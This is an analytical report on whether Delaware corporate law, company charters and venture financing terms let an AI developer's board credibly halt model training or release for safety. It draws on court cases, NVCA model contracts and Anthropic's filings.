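# Can financing contracts credibly give a board the power to halt AI development for safety?

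## What would make a board's power to halt credible?

Companies that develop advanced AI models finance the work by selling shares to investors, paying staff partly in shares, and renting computing power under contracts that can run for years. The investors, staff and computing suppliers expect the company to keep building and selling models. A halt conflicts with that expectation. It is a decision to stop training a model, withhold its release or withdraw it from use because someone in charge judges it unsafe. Financing contracts can make a halt harder to order or harder to undo. In this report, a lever is a term in a contract or a company's charter that changes who can order a halt, who can undo one, or what they lose by doing so.

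### Boards, shares and charters

Most American startups are Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages such a company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, an explainer on the state's website, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's jobs. Executives handle the daily work. Directors who want a model held back will therefore ordinarily tell the chief executive to hold it back, and they can fire a chief executive who refuses. Delaware courts seldom second-guess directors who are careful and have no conflict of interest, but it is less clear how far that latitude covers a very expensive halt.

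Founders and staff mostly hold common stock, which entitles them to whatever remains after everyone with a prior claim is paid. Venture investors buy preferred stock. Its main feature is the liquidation preference, which Weiss describes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. If the company is sold, preferred holders can either take a fixed sum first, usually what they put in, or convert to common stock and share in the whole price. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a company. If it later sells for $300 million, the investor takes the $100 million back, since a tenth would be only $30 million. If it sells for $5 billion, the investor converts and takes $500 million. Venture funds depend on sales like the second, because a few huge successes have to pay for many failures. A short halt may well threaten the $500 million, though it rarely threatens the $100 million. The lead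 investor in each big funding round usually gets a board seat, and at a late-stage startup investors may hold most of the seats.

Employees earn their shares over time, a process called vesting. It typically takes four years, with nothing earned in the first, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, so some companies arrange tender offers, in which the company or an outside investor buys shares from staff at a set price for a few weeks. An engineer with nearly all their savings in unlisted shares and a tender offer due in the autumn has a strong interest in whether a model ships that summer.

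A private contract, such as a computing lease or an investor's side agreement, binds the parties who signed it, and they can change it whenever they all agree. A company also files a charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) with the state. The charter sets out the classes of shares and the powers and rights of each, and it binds every shareholder, including people who buy in years later. H2O's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a chapter of an open-licence casebook, compares the charter to a constitution and says it is not a "forever" contract. The board must propose any amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must normally approve it. However, shareholders who elect the directors can replace a board that will not propose the amendment they want.

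Two further rules in the Delaware Code matter for halts. If an amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, that class gets its own vote on it. And if a charter requires more than a simple majority for some action, only that same larger majority can remove the requirement. A charter can therefore give one group of holders a veto over changes to its own powers, even if that group doesn't profit from the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the maker of the Claude models filed before its stock market listing, describes a share structure that separates voting power from claims on profits. Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, have the same claim on profits but generally no vote. Class T shares have no claim on profits, but through them a trust of financially disinterested trustees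 generally elects and removes a majority of the board.

### Three kinds of halt

During a training halt, the company keeps selling its existing models but its next model arrives later, so the first to lose are shareholders who paid a price that assumed it would come on time. The company also loses money on rented chips unless it can move them to other work. A chip supplier with a fixed contract still gets paid, and loses only if the developer orders less next time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first phase of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

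When a board halts a release, the company has already spent the money to train the model but has not yet earned any revenue from it. Customers may have planned around the launch date, and the company may have reserved capacity to serve them. A cloud firm that resells the model loses its margin too. According to Lotz, Amodei's essay listed pausing model launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety practices.

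Withdrawing a released model is the most abrupt kind of halt, since it stops existing revenue and breaks products that customers have built on the model. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because of a Trump administration directive against their use by foreign nationals, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Because the government ordered this withdrawal, it gives some idea of the disruption but shows very little about what a board would choose to do.

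In none of these episodes did a board oppose a management that wanted to continue. Amodei announced the training delay himself and argued for it. A chief executive who wants to stop needs no special charter powers. The levers matter when management wants to continue and someone else has to be able to refuse.

### Why a promise to stop is hard to keep

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says he believes AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He may well mean it, but a company can make this promise at almost no cost, and keeping it later could be extremely expensive.

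Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise a halt if a model fails some safety test. The promise has an immediate benefit, *B*, from attracting recruits who care about safety and getting a warmer reception from regulators. A halt would cost *C*, and the chance that a model ever fails the test is *p*. The promise is worth making if *B* is larger than *p* × *C*. If *B* is $50 million, *C* is $1 billion and *p* is 2%, the expected cost is $20 million, so the board makes the promise. Two years later, a model fails the test. The company already has the $50 million benefit, and *p* is now 1, so it compares the $1 billion cost of halting with *K*, the amount it would forfeit by breaking its word. On money alone, the promise holds only if *K* is larger than *C*.

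A penalty for overriding a halt can make the board's power credible only if someone who does not gain from continuing development either collects the penalty or can refuse to amend the contract. Suppose the penalty is $1.5 billion, and the investors who would collect it also own nearly all of the company. The penalty would then mostly transfer their own money back to them, while the halt would cost them $1 billion. They will waive the penalty, and everyone who signed the original agreement will sign the amendment, which economists call renegotiation. The people the halt would have protected are mostly members of the public, who never signed the contract and so cannot block the amendment.

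A promise that a company makes only to itself is weaker still. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without the necessary safeguards. *The Voluntary Brake* recounts how the new version moved away from that unilateral hard stop. The company still delayed training nine months later, so the rewrite doesn't prove that it had become unwilling to halt. But the decision now depends more on whoever is in charge at the time. Some freedom to revise the policy is useful, because a safety test can turn out to be flawed and a rule that nobody can change would keep it in place.

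### Who pushes back

A board has to consider more than formal voting power. Weiss argues that money, computing power and key people can matter as much as board seats, and that the useful question is which stakeholder's loss would most threaten the company's survival.

Investors can decline to fund the next round, and their reluctance also discourages other potential investors. Compute partners, the companies that supply an AI developer with chips or cloud capacity and often invest in it too, can use both the supply and the funding to put pressure on the developer. Microsoft provided OpenAI with both capital and computing, and critics cited by Weiss saw this as close to control.

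Employees with equity can leave if a lab pauses. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an essay whose author disclaims inside knowledge of the labs, points out that angry staff could quietly break a pause from within or speed up a competitor by joining it. A lab that expects this has a reason never to pause. The essay recommends keeping capabilities researchers content during a pause, which is sensible but makes a pause more expensive.

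### A 90-day delay, and four conditions

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive facing a launch delay after the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity. An invented example shows how quickly such a delay could use up a company's cash. A developer plans to launch a model on 1 June and expects it to bring in $200 million a month, the company's only income. Reserved computing costs $50 million a month, everything else costs $100 million a month, and the company has $400 million in the bank. In May, the safety team asks for 90 more days of testing. Without the launch, the company loses $150 million a month and runs out of cash around day 80.

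The investors offer a bridging loan if the model ships on time. The cloud supplier, which is also a shareholder, will defer its bills on the same condition. A tender offer scheduled for July depends on the launch, and two senior researchers have been meeting with a rival.

A credible power to halt requires **authority**, meaning that someone in the company has the right to insist on a delay over the chief executive's objection. A general statement that the board is ultimately responsible is not enough. Sharma wants the rules to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who may override it, with the reasons recorded before release. Under *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an earlier proposal for AI developers, a failed evaluation would start a pause, and the developer would resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. Without an agreed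 end point, people would keep reopening the argument over whether to stop.

**Durability** is protection against amendment. If the investors in the example can vote away the safety team's rights in June, or replace the directors who back the team, those rights last only until the investors object to them. This condition follows from the renegotiation problem, and whether it is met depends on whose consent a change requires.

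If the rule stands but the chief executive releases the model anyway, perhaps calling it a limited preview, **enforcement** depends on a person or body both able and willing to act on the breach. Potential enforcers often lack one or the other. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (2024) observes that typically only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and that they are too busy and short-staffed to do much of it. It proposes giving outsiders enforcement powers they can use in practice. But an investor with the right to sue has little reason to do so if the breach has just doubled the value of their shares.

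The last condition is **endurance**, enough money and staff to last through the halt. The invented company fails this condition on day 80, however good its charter is. Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they have the finance chief model how a 90-day delay would affect computing bills, customer obligations, cash and pay. The model would show whether using the safeguard would set off a financial crisis. He offers the 90 days as a stress test, not a universal standard. Real developers' computing obligations are a separate and much larger matter.

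Endurance matters even when the people in control are entirely sincere, as a small model by Weiss shows. A mission guardian, a person or body that has no financial stake and can overrule investors, controls a startup with a single product. Adding a safety feature would raise the product's net value to society by 10 points. The startup's only investor threatens to cut off funding, which would close the company, unless the product ships at once without the feature. Closure counts as zero. If the product without the feature is worth 5, the guardian ships it, and society gets 5 instead of 15. If it is worth −5, the guardian lets the company close, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. The threat changes nothing only when the product is harmful even with the feature, at −15 without it and −5 with it.

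The model depends on the investor's threat being believable, but an investor who closes a promising company destroys their own stake. A guardian with other sources of money could defy the threat. The guardian who ships the bare product worth 5 gives way for decent reasons, so more cash would help but a more virtuous replacement would not.

Sharma tests a board by asking who may order a pause, whether the company can pay for it, and what happens to managers who ignore it. These questions correspond fairly closely to authority, endurance and enforcement; durability is an additional criterion. Sharma is mostly concerned with whether a company will follow its rules under commercial pressure, but a company that can renegotiate might change the rules first and then follow them scrupulously.

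Every mechanism, from an investor's veto to a special voting share, must be judged against all four conditions, and the benefits of combining mechanisms do not simply add up. A term that makes a halt more durable may also make the shares less attractive, and Weiss thinks unusual structures can deter both investors and skilled employees. A company could therefore strengthen its board's right to halt development but reduce how long it can afford a halt.

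## Does the law let a board halt, and can a contract strengthen that right?

A Delaware board already has the power to halt AI development. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, puts the company's business under the board's direction, and that business includes training, releasing and withdrawing models. The board can also delegate its full power to stop a launch to a safety committee of one or more directors.

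Suppose a board delays a launch by 90 days because the safety team wants more testing, and the company loses $600 million in sales. A shareholder sues the directors. Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. To overcome this presumption, the shareholder must show that most of the directors had a personal stake in the delay or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Weiss explains that a shareholder who can't show either must prove that the directors acted in bad faith or that their decision was irrational.

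The shareholder will probably lose. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from carefully chosen experts, so a written evaluation from the safety team is valuable protection. A charter can also excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though *The Delaware Way* notes that it cannot excuse disloyalty.

Shareholders who oppose a halt have a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director without giving a reason. But if directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove them unless the charter says otherwise, and if one class of shares elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Unless directors have some protection of this kind, shareholders can remove them for halting development even if a court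 upholds the halt.

### Whose interests the directors serve

*In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a ruling of Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, distinguishes two standards. The standard of conduct describes what directors ought to do, and the standard of review is the test a judge applies afterwards. The standard of review is always more forgiving, so judges may tolerate a decision that directors were not supposed to make.

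Venture funds had bought preferred stock in Trados, a translation software company, and placed their own people on its board. By 2004 the company was growing, but too slowly to give the funds a large return, and their directors began looking for a way to exit the investment. The board adopted a bonus plan that paid executives for selling the company even if the common stockholders got nothing. In 2005 a competitor bought Trados for $60 million. The executives received $7.8 million, the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million of the $57.9 million their shares entitled them to, and the common stockholders received nothing.

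A common stockholder sued, arguing that the board should have kept the company going. Because most of the directors had conflicts of interest, Laster did not apply the business judgment rule and made them prove that the sale was entirely fair. They had followed an unfair process, and some of their testimony was hard to believe. The directors still won, because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

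Under the reasoning in *Trados*, preferred investors get what their contract promises, and beyond that directors should generally favor the common stock. An investor's anger about a halt therefore doesn't by itself give them a legal claim. Laster quotes an earlier ruling that "directors are not thermometers" that register every change in shareholders' mood. Investors who want more leverage have to negotiate for it, for instance by securing a right to make the company buy back their shares.

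However, favoring the common stock doesn't necessarily favor caution. A struggling AI developer might be able to sell today for just enough to pay off its preferred investors, leaving common holders with nothing. A risky launch could make the common holders rich, and they would be no worse off if it failed, so a board that follows *Trados* closely has a reason to launch.

The law on conflicts of interest helps a safety-minded director more. A director employed by the company's cloud supplier may gain from a launch in ways that other shareholders do not. If most of the board has such ties and votes to end a halt, the directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule, although leaving the decision to an independent committee may restore some of it. But the lawsuit would still be a shareholder's claim over a loss to the company or its shareholders, which is not the harm that a safety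 halt is mainly meant to prevent.

Laster also repeats the orthodox view that directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting shareholders in the long run. Many halts can be justified this way, since an unsafe product can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and action by regulators. The justification is weaker when the possible harm far exceeds the company's value. If a company worth $10 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. But shareholders can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $100 million, and a delay that costs them $600 million seems to leave them worse off.

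A board that halted anyway would probably survive a lawsuit, because a judge is unlikely to redo this calculation. It would still depart from the standard of conduct as Laster describes it. Weiss reports that some scholars think directors who put other people first are practically safe from liability unless they openly admit it. A safety board would presumably want to tell its staff and the public the real reason for stopping, and on this view doing so could expose its directors to liability.

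### What changes in a public benefit corporation or an LLC

A public benefit corporation (PBC) removes much of this awkwardness. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. In the example above, PBC directors could count the whole $10 billion of expected damage and record it in the minutes as their reason for halting. They meet their duty to shareholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

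The same test protects directors who consider the risk and decide to launch. Under section 365(b), these provisions create no duty to the people whose interests the directors weigh, so someone harmed by a model cannot use the balancing requirement to sue the board that released it.

Under Section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can bring that kind of suit. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that means $10 billion of stock. Once the company lists on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough. A listing therefore allows many more shareholders to challenge a reckless launch, but also to claim that a halt gave too little weight to their financial interests.

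Other parts of the statute weaken enforcement further. Owning shares does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict of interest, so a chief executive with a large stake can usually vote on a launch. If directors without a conflict fail to balance the required interests, that failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith in deciding whether the charter excuses them from damages. A company can change this rule in its charter, which would be one way to make directors take the public's interests more seriously. The statute also requires the board to report on the company's public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders.

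A limited liability company, or LLC, offers more freedom. Its operating agreement can reduce or eliminate the managers' duties to the owners, or require managers to put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI used an LLC for its for-profit arm until its recent restructuring. Weiss warns that LLCs can put investors off because they raise tax and regulatory problems for venture funds and require unfamiliar paperwork. Removing duties so that managers cannot be sued for halting too readily may also protect them from suits over a reckless launch, unless the agreement creates a new duty and names someone who can enforce it.

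### Promises not to sue

Investors in an ordinary corporation can also promise in advance not to sue its directors. In *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al*, Laster (2023) held that such a promise can sometimes cover claims for breach of the duty of loyalty. Many Delaware lawyers had believed it never could, according to Morris James (2023).

The case concerned Fugue, a cloud security startup that had raised almost $39 million from a group of venture funds. After failing to find a buyer, it needed cash. An investor named George Rich led a rescue investment of roughly $8 million, on condition that the funds sign a voting agreement. The funds promised to support any later sale of the company that met eight requirements, and not to sue over such a sale, even for a breach of the directors' duties.

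A potential buyer got in touch within months. According to the funds' complaint, the three remaining directors then issued more stock at the rescue price, some of it to Rich and another director, and granted themselves large stock options. The board later sold the company for $120 million, and the funds sued.

Laster refused to strike down the promise entirely, because it covered a specific kind of transaction and experienced investors had understood it and received something in return. He still let their claims over the sale proceed, because the promise could not protect people who intentionally caused harm, and the alleged facts suggested the defendants might have.

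An AI company could write a similar promise for a release halt. Each large investor might agree not to sue over a delay of up to 180 days if the model had failed a named test and an outside reviewer had confirmed the result. That is fairly close to the kind of specific promise Laster accepted. However, he was considering the sale of a company, and a court might treat a product delay differently. An agreement never to sue over anything the board calls a safety decision would be the kind of broad waiver he warned is a "non-starter."

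The promise binds only the people who sign it. Laster thought that even a narrow version would probably be unreasonable for ordinary retail shareholders, and Hinckley Allen's *Delaware Court Decision Highlights That Covenants Not to Sue in Drag-Along Provisions* adds that such a promise may fail against employees who receive shares as an incentive. It therefore works best while a company has a few dozen professional investors. Weiss also doubts that it would protect directors who deliberately sacrificed shareholders' wealth for safety, as the directors in the trillion-dollar example would.

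A charter can protect directors more directly. Laster notes that if the charter limits a company's purpose, directors have to pursue that purpose even when something else would be more profitable. OpenAI applies a similar idea to safety decisions, in which directors must consider only its mission. A charter could go further and forbid the company to release any model that fails a specified evaluation.

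Such a ban might also give a public official outside the company something to enforce. Section 124, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, covers acts that a company has no power to perform. These acts are not automatically invalid, but a shareholder can ask a court to block them, the company can sue the directors responsible, and the state's attorney general can seek an order against unauthorized business. Section 124 sets no 2% threshold. However, a judge might not treat the launch of a model as an act beyond the company's powers. The ban would also have to define failure precisely, and an overworked attorney general might not act.

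### Contracts that bind the board

A company can also sign an agreement that gives someone else a say over the board's decisions. The main test of such agreements began in 2014, when Ken Moelis took his investment bank public. InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026) reports that he held 96.8% of the votes and that a separate agreement required the board to get his approval for major actions. The agreement also required the board to recommend his choices for a majority of its seats, according to Milbank's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Validity of New Wave Stockholder Agreement Terms*.

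A pension fund that held shares in the bank sued in 2023, and the Court of Chancery held these terms invalid in February 2024. Section 141(a) lets a charter take such power away from the board, but Moelis had used a private contract.

Delaware's legislature soon responded with section 122(18), which lets a company make this kind of contract with current or prospective shareholders. The company can promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the consent of named people or bodies. It can also promise that its directors will or will not act in a particular way. Weiss cites commentators who think a board could now sign away nearly all of its powers, but courts have not yet settled the section's limits.

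The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision on 20 January 2026 because the pension fund had sued too late. The fund had bought its shares in November 2014 and waited more than eight years to sue. Reed Smith's *Moelis Reversed* explains that the agreement was voidable rather than void because the company could lawfully have achieved the same result by amending its charter. Unreasonable delay can bar a challenge to a voidable agreement, but not to a void one. The court did not decide whether the terms had been valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that it also did not address the substance of section 122(18).

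Section 122(18) could greatly help a board that wants to bind its successors. Suppose an AI company sells one share to a nonprofit safety institute and promises the institute not to release a model that fails a named test unless a panel of outside experts consents. If the chief executive tried to launch the model anyway, the institute could sue for breach of contract without owning 2% of the stock. Members of the public still could not sue.

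An investor can also use the same section to get a board to give up part of its power to halt, by obtaining a promise that the company will never delay a launch for more than 30 days without the investor's consent.

The charter can prevent such a deal, but only if its wording is strong enough. Section 122(18) makes a contract term unenforceable against the company to the extent that it conflicts with the charter. But a charter clause that merely authorizes the board to do something does not conflict with a contract that restricts the board from doing it. The investor's 30-day limit would therefore survive a charter clause that reads "the board may halt any release." A clause that prohibits releasing a model that has failed its tests, or forbids the company to sign contracts that limit a halt, would be much more likely to override the limit.

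Safety contracts also have weaknesses. The company and the institute can ordinarily amend their contract without anyone else's consent, so its durability depends on how the institute behaves under pressure. Directors also cannot sign a contract if signing would breach their duties, and Weiss notes that shareholders might sue them for honoring one when they should have broken it and paid damages.

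If the company launches early, a nonprofit institute with one share loses almost no money, so a court might award it very little in damages. Breaching the contract would then add only a small cost to launching. The institute needs a court order that stops the release. Section 122(18) leaves the available remedies to whatever law governs the contract, so the institute's lawyers should determine whether that law allows such an order before anyone signs.

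### Is the fear of lawsuits overstated?

OpenAI and Anthropic both presented their unusual legal forms partly as a way to let directors put safety ahead of profit. Weiss thinks the fear of shareholder suits behind this reasoning is "largely overstated." Courts defer to boards, investors could promise not to sue, and venture funds rarely sue a startup's founders or even criticize them in public, because they want future founders to like them. When startup investors do sue, it is usually over a funding round or a sale of the company. If Weiss is right, a PBC or an LLC gives directors little authority that an ordinary corporation's board lacks.

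This is persuasive for a short halt at a privately held company, but less so for a long one. A halt that uses up the company's cash may force it into a rescue financing like Fugue's, and investors who would never sue over a product decision may well sue over that. Public shareholders also lack a venture fund's reputational reasons not to sue. The investor that sued Moelis, for example, was a pension fund, which doesn't need to attract founders.

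Most suits over a halt would probably still fail, so Weiss seems right about what happens in court. But directors also ask their lawyers what they ought to do, and many will want to follow the advice even when nobody could punish them for ignoring it. PBC status matters to these directors in the trillion-dollar case because it lets them halt because of the harm to outsiders and be honest about that reason.

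A more serious objection is that the law permits a board to halt but doesn't require it to. *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, opposed OpenAI's restructuring. A second letter from the campaign it began, quoted by Weiss, called a PBC's obligation to its public purpose "toothless in practice." Shareholders rarely have a reason to enforce that obligation, and Weiss knows of no reported Delaware case in which they tried. Weiss accepts the point and replies that companies can write stronger enforcement rights into their charters and contracts. But someone with bargaining power has to want those rights, and investors putting in billions of dollars may want the opposite.

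Corporate law requires a board to stop a launch that would be illegal. Directors may not break the law for profit, and they must try in good faith to make sure the company follows the rules that apply to it. If a statute or a regulator barred the release of a dangerous model, the board would have to hold it back. Where no such rule exists, the decision is left to the directors' judgment.

By default, Delaware law gives the authority to halt to whoever holds the board seats, including directors whom investors elect the day after a halt. A company has to make a halt durable through its charter, above all through the terms that decide who can remove directors. The law gives some enforcement rights, but almost entirely to shareholders, so an enforcer who doesn't profit from the launch needs a contract or a charter right. The company's ability to endure a halt depends entirely on money and contracts,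 because a board's legal right to stop doesn't postpone the company's computing bills.

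## How do investor vetoes and staged funding affect a halt?

The model contracts that most American venture investors start from give them hardly any power to forbid a halt, but several ways to make one unaffordable. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the investors' trade body, publishes these contracts, and lawyers adapt them to each deal. Robert Bartlett, a law professor whom Weiss cites, found that 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed the NVCA's model. The largest AI developers negotiate their own terms, but the model shows what an investor would normally ask for.

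### What investors can veto

A charter's protective provisions list the actions a company may not take without the consent of a set proportion of its preferred stockholders. The list in NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* includes selling or dissolving the company, amending the charter, issuing shares that rank equally with or ahead of the investors' own, borrowing beyond an agreed limit and changing the size of the board. It does not include training, releasing or withdrawing products.

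An investor would find it hard to prevent halts with a veto, because a veto blocks an action and a halt is mostly inaction. When a board leaves a finished model unreleased or doesn't start the next training run, the investor has no proposal to reject. Withdrawing a released model or shutting down a run already under way is more like an action, so an investor could ask for a veto over those decisions. To prevent other halts, the investor would need the company to promise to train or release a model by a certain date, which is a much more demanding commitment.

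The existing vetoes matter more once a halt starts to cost money. The hypothetical developer runs out of cash around day 80 of a 90-day delay. Its board could sell new preferred shares, borrow, or grant staff more equity to retain them. Under the model charter, investors can block the sale of any shares that rank equally with their own. Depending on the optional wording the parties chose, investors or their directors may also be able to block the loan and the staff grants. Investors who have no right to order the launch can therefore block funding the company needs to postpone it.

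Even a sympathetic new investor's money may arrive too late. NVCA's (2025) model investors' rights agreement gives major existing investors 20 days to decide whether to buy their portion of any new shares, then another ten to buy what others declined, which uses up 30 of the 80 days. An optional clause lets the company sell the shares first and offer existing investors their portion afterwards. A company that might need emergency money during a halt should ask for that clause.

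An earlier version of the agreement, from NVCA (2024), contains an optional list of decisions that need the votes of investor-elected directors. Two of these decisions could affect a halt. One is firing an executive officer, so a board might need an investor's director to agree before it could dismiss a chief executive who refused to stop. The other is a material change to the annual budget, which a long training halt would probably require. Lawyers could exempt safety halts from both requirements with one sentence, but someone would have to think of adding it during fundraising, when the company is eager to close.

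An investor veto can support a halt if it covers starting again. For example, a charter could require a particular shareholder's consent before the company releases a model that has failed a named test. Release is an action, so a veto can block it. But the shareholder has to want safety, because ordinary investors would consent as soon as the delay became expensive.

A mission guardian would have more freedom as a shareholder with a veto than as one director among several. The NVCA notes that directors owe duties to the company and all its stockholders, even when one investor chose them, while stockholders may generally use a consent right in their own interest. The guardian should also hold its own class of share, separate from the investors' preferred stock. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) describes how a stock market listing can trigger the mandatory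 conversion of preferred stock into common stock. A safety veto attached to that preferred stock would disappear along with the investors' other special rights.

If a company ignores an investor's veto, a court might not reverse the company's action. In one Delaware case that the NVCA's drafters discuss, a company issued promissory notes without a preferred investor's required consent. The court left the notes in place because money could compensate the investor and cancelling them might have bankrupted the company. Their model charter now offers wording that makes any unapproved act void from the start, and Delaware courts have enforced similar wording in other agreements without weighing the harm to each side. This remedy is strong for a share issue but much weaker for a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded. A guardian would need advance notice of each release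 and enough time to get a court order first.

### Board seats, and control that moves

Under the model charter, preferred holders elect some directors, common holders elect others, and all the holders voting together elect the rest. Suppose preferred and common holders each elect two directors, all the holders together elect a fifth, and the board votes three to two to withhold a model. Investors who hold most of the combined votes can replace the fifth director and reverse the decision. They may not have to wait for the annual meeting, because the model voting agreement from NVCA (2025) obliges the company to try to call a special meeting when anyone entitled to choose a director asks for one.

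*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) offers a theory of why investors would want control only some of the time. A founder without money needs an investor, and their contract cannot specify the right decision for every situation. The founder also benefits from running the company in ways the investor does not share.

As an invented example, suppose a company can either close or continue after a year. Closing pays the investor $60 million. Continuing pays the investor $50 million if the year was good and $20 million if it was bad, and the founder values staying in business at $30 million either way. Continuing is therefore worth a combined $80 million to the two of them after a good year, which is more than the $60 million from closing, but only $50 million after a bad year, when closing is better.

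If the investor always has control, the company closes even after a good year, because the founder has no money to pay the investor to keep it open. If the founder always has control, the investor must pay $30 million to close the company after a bad year, and is left with only $30 million. If good and bad years are equally likely, the investor expects $40 million and so will not put in, say, $50 million. But if control passes to the investor only after a bad year, the company stays open after a good year and closes after a bad one, which is the better choice in each case, and the investor expects $55 million.

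A safety halt fits badly into such a contract because it cuts revenue. This looks like poor performance on any financial measure, so control may pass to the investors because the board was careful. The model also includes only two people, and a contract that suits them both can still be terrible for a third person whom the product harms. A company could keep the structure but change the trigger, so that failing a safety test moves the release decision to a guardian and passing one moves it back. It could also exclude the months of a certified halt from any financial target that affects control.

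Real venture contracts resemble the theory fairly closely. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined 213 investments that 14 venture firms made in 119 companies. Many of the contracts tied votes, board seats or further funding to performance. Investors tended to gain full control when a company did badly, and to give up most of their control rights, but not their claim on profits, when it did very well. Investors had a majority of the board in about 25% of cases, founders in about 14%, and neither side in about 61%. Most of these contracts date from the 1990s and involved far smaller sums than an AI developer raises today. Still, they suggest that founders often have the freedom to halt development when their company is doing very well, but could lose it if the halt lasts long enough to hurt the company's results.

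### Getting the money back, or selling the company

A redemption right lets investors make the company buy back their shares, usually after some years. This gives them a limited way to punish a halt, particularly one that delays a stock market listing. The company can pay only if it has the money, and Delaware law restricts how much of that money it may use.

Ridgely (2011), in *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc*, explained how little an investor's right to demand cash for its shares may be worth. A group of funds invested $26.6 million in ThoughtWorks, a technology company, in April 2000. If the company had not gone public within five years, the funds could demand cash for their shares "out of any funds legally available." The dot-com crash ended any hope of going public. When the funds demanded their money in 2005, the board replied that the company needed all its cash as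 working capital. A court ruled that the board could rely on this reason for only one year.

The funds tried again in 2006, asking for $45 million. After taking legal and financial advice, the board decided that $500,000 was available, and it reassessed the amount every quarter for the next four years. ThoughtWorks also looked for loans. Its advisers approached 70 possible lenders and two offered definite terms, but the funds rejected a condition of the better offer. By September 2010 the company had paid out $4.1 million, and the funds claimed it owed them more than $64 million.

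The Delaware Supreme Court sided with the company. Judges defer to a board's estimate of what the company can pay unless the board acted in bad faith, used unreliable methods, or was so far off that its figure amounted to fraud. The funds' expert had valued the company's equity at between $68 million and $137 million, but had not considered how the company would find the cash or whether it could survive the payment. Richards, Layton & Finger's *SV Investment Partners, LLC v. ThoughtWorks, Inc* (2011) explains that the trial court had rejected the argument that "funds legally available" means surplus, the excess of a company's net assets over its stated capital, but the Supreme Court did not need to settle that question.

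A halted AI developer that is spending its cash quickly would probably be in ThoughtWorks' position, so its investors could not use redemption to take its remaining cash. A developer that had just raised several billion dollars could lose more to redemption. An unpaid claim that keeps growing could also deter new investors. The rule protects a reckless company equally well. If a safety institute negotiated the right to make a developer buy back the institute's shares after an unsafe release, it might prove that it was owed the money but collect very little.

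Drag-along rights are more dangerous to a halt. They let a specified group of shareholders force the others to join in a sale of the company. In the NVCA's voting agreement, a set percentage of preferred holders must approve the sale, and the parties can also require approval from the board, from founders and managers who hold common stock, or from both. The drafters warn that, because of the *Trados* decision, requiring the board's approval exposes directors to claims that they breached their duties. A merger would need that approval anyway, but a sale of shares may not. If the agreement doesn't require it, investors may be able to sell the shares to a buyer who will elect new directors and launch the model.

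The agreement lets the parties choose which groups must approve a sale, so they could require a guardian's approval. The leading AI developers are also partly protected by their size, because hardly anyone can afford to buy a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Paying in stages

Investors can resist a halt without a veto or a forced sale if they haven't yet paid all their money. Under staged financing, they pay part at the start and the rest later. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes a $10 million round in which investors pay half upfront and half when the company reaches $10 million in annual recurring revenue. Such deals were already common in drug development, where payments follow regulatory approvals, and the law firm sees them spreading to technology startups. The NVCA (2025) added terms for them to its model documents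 that October.

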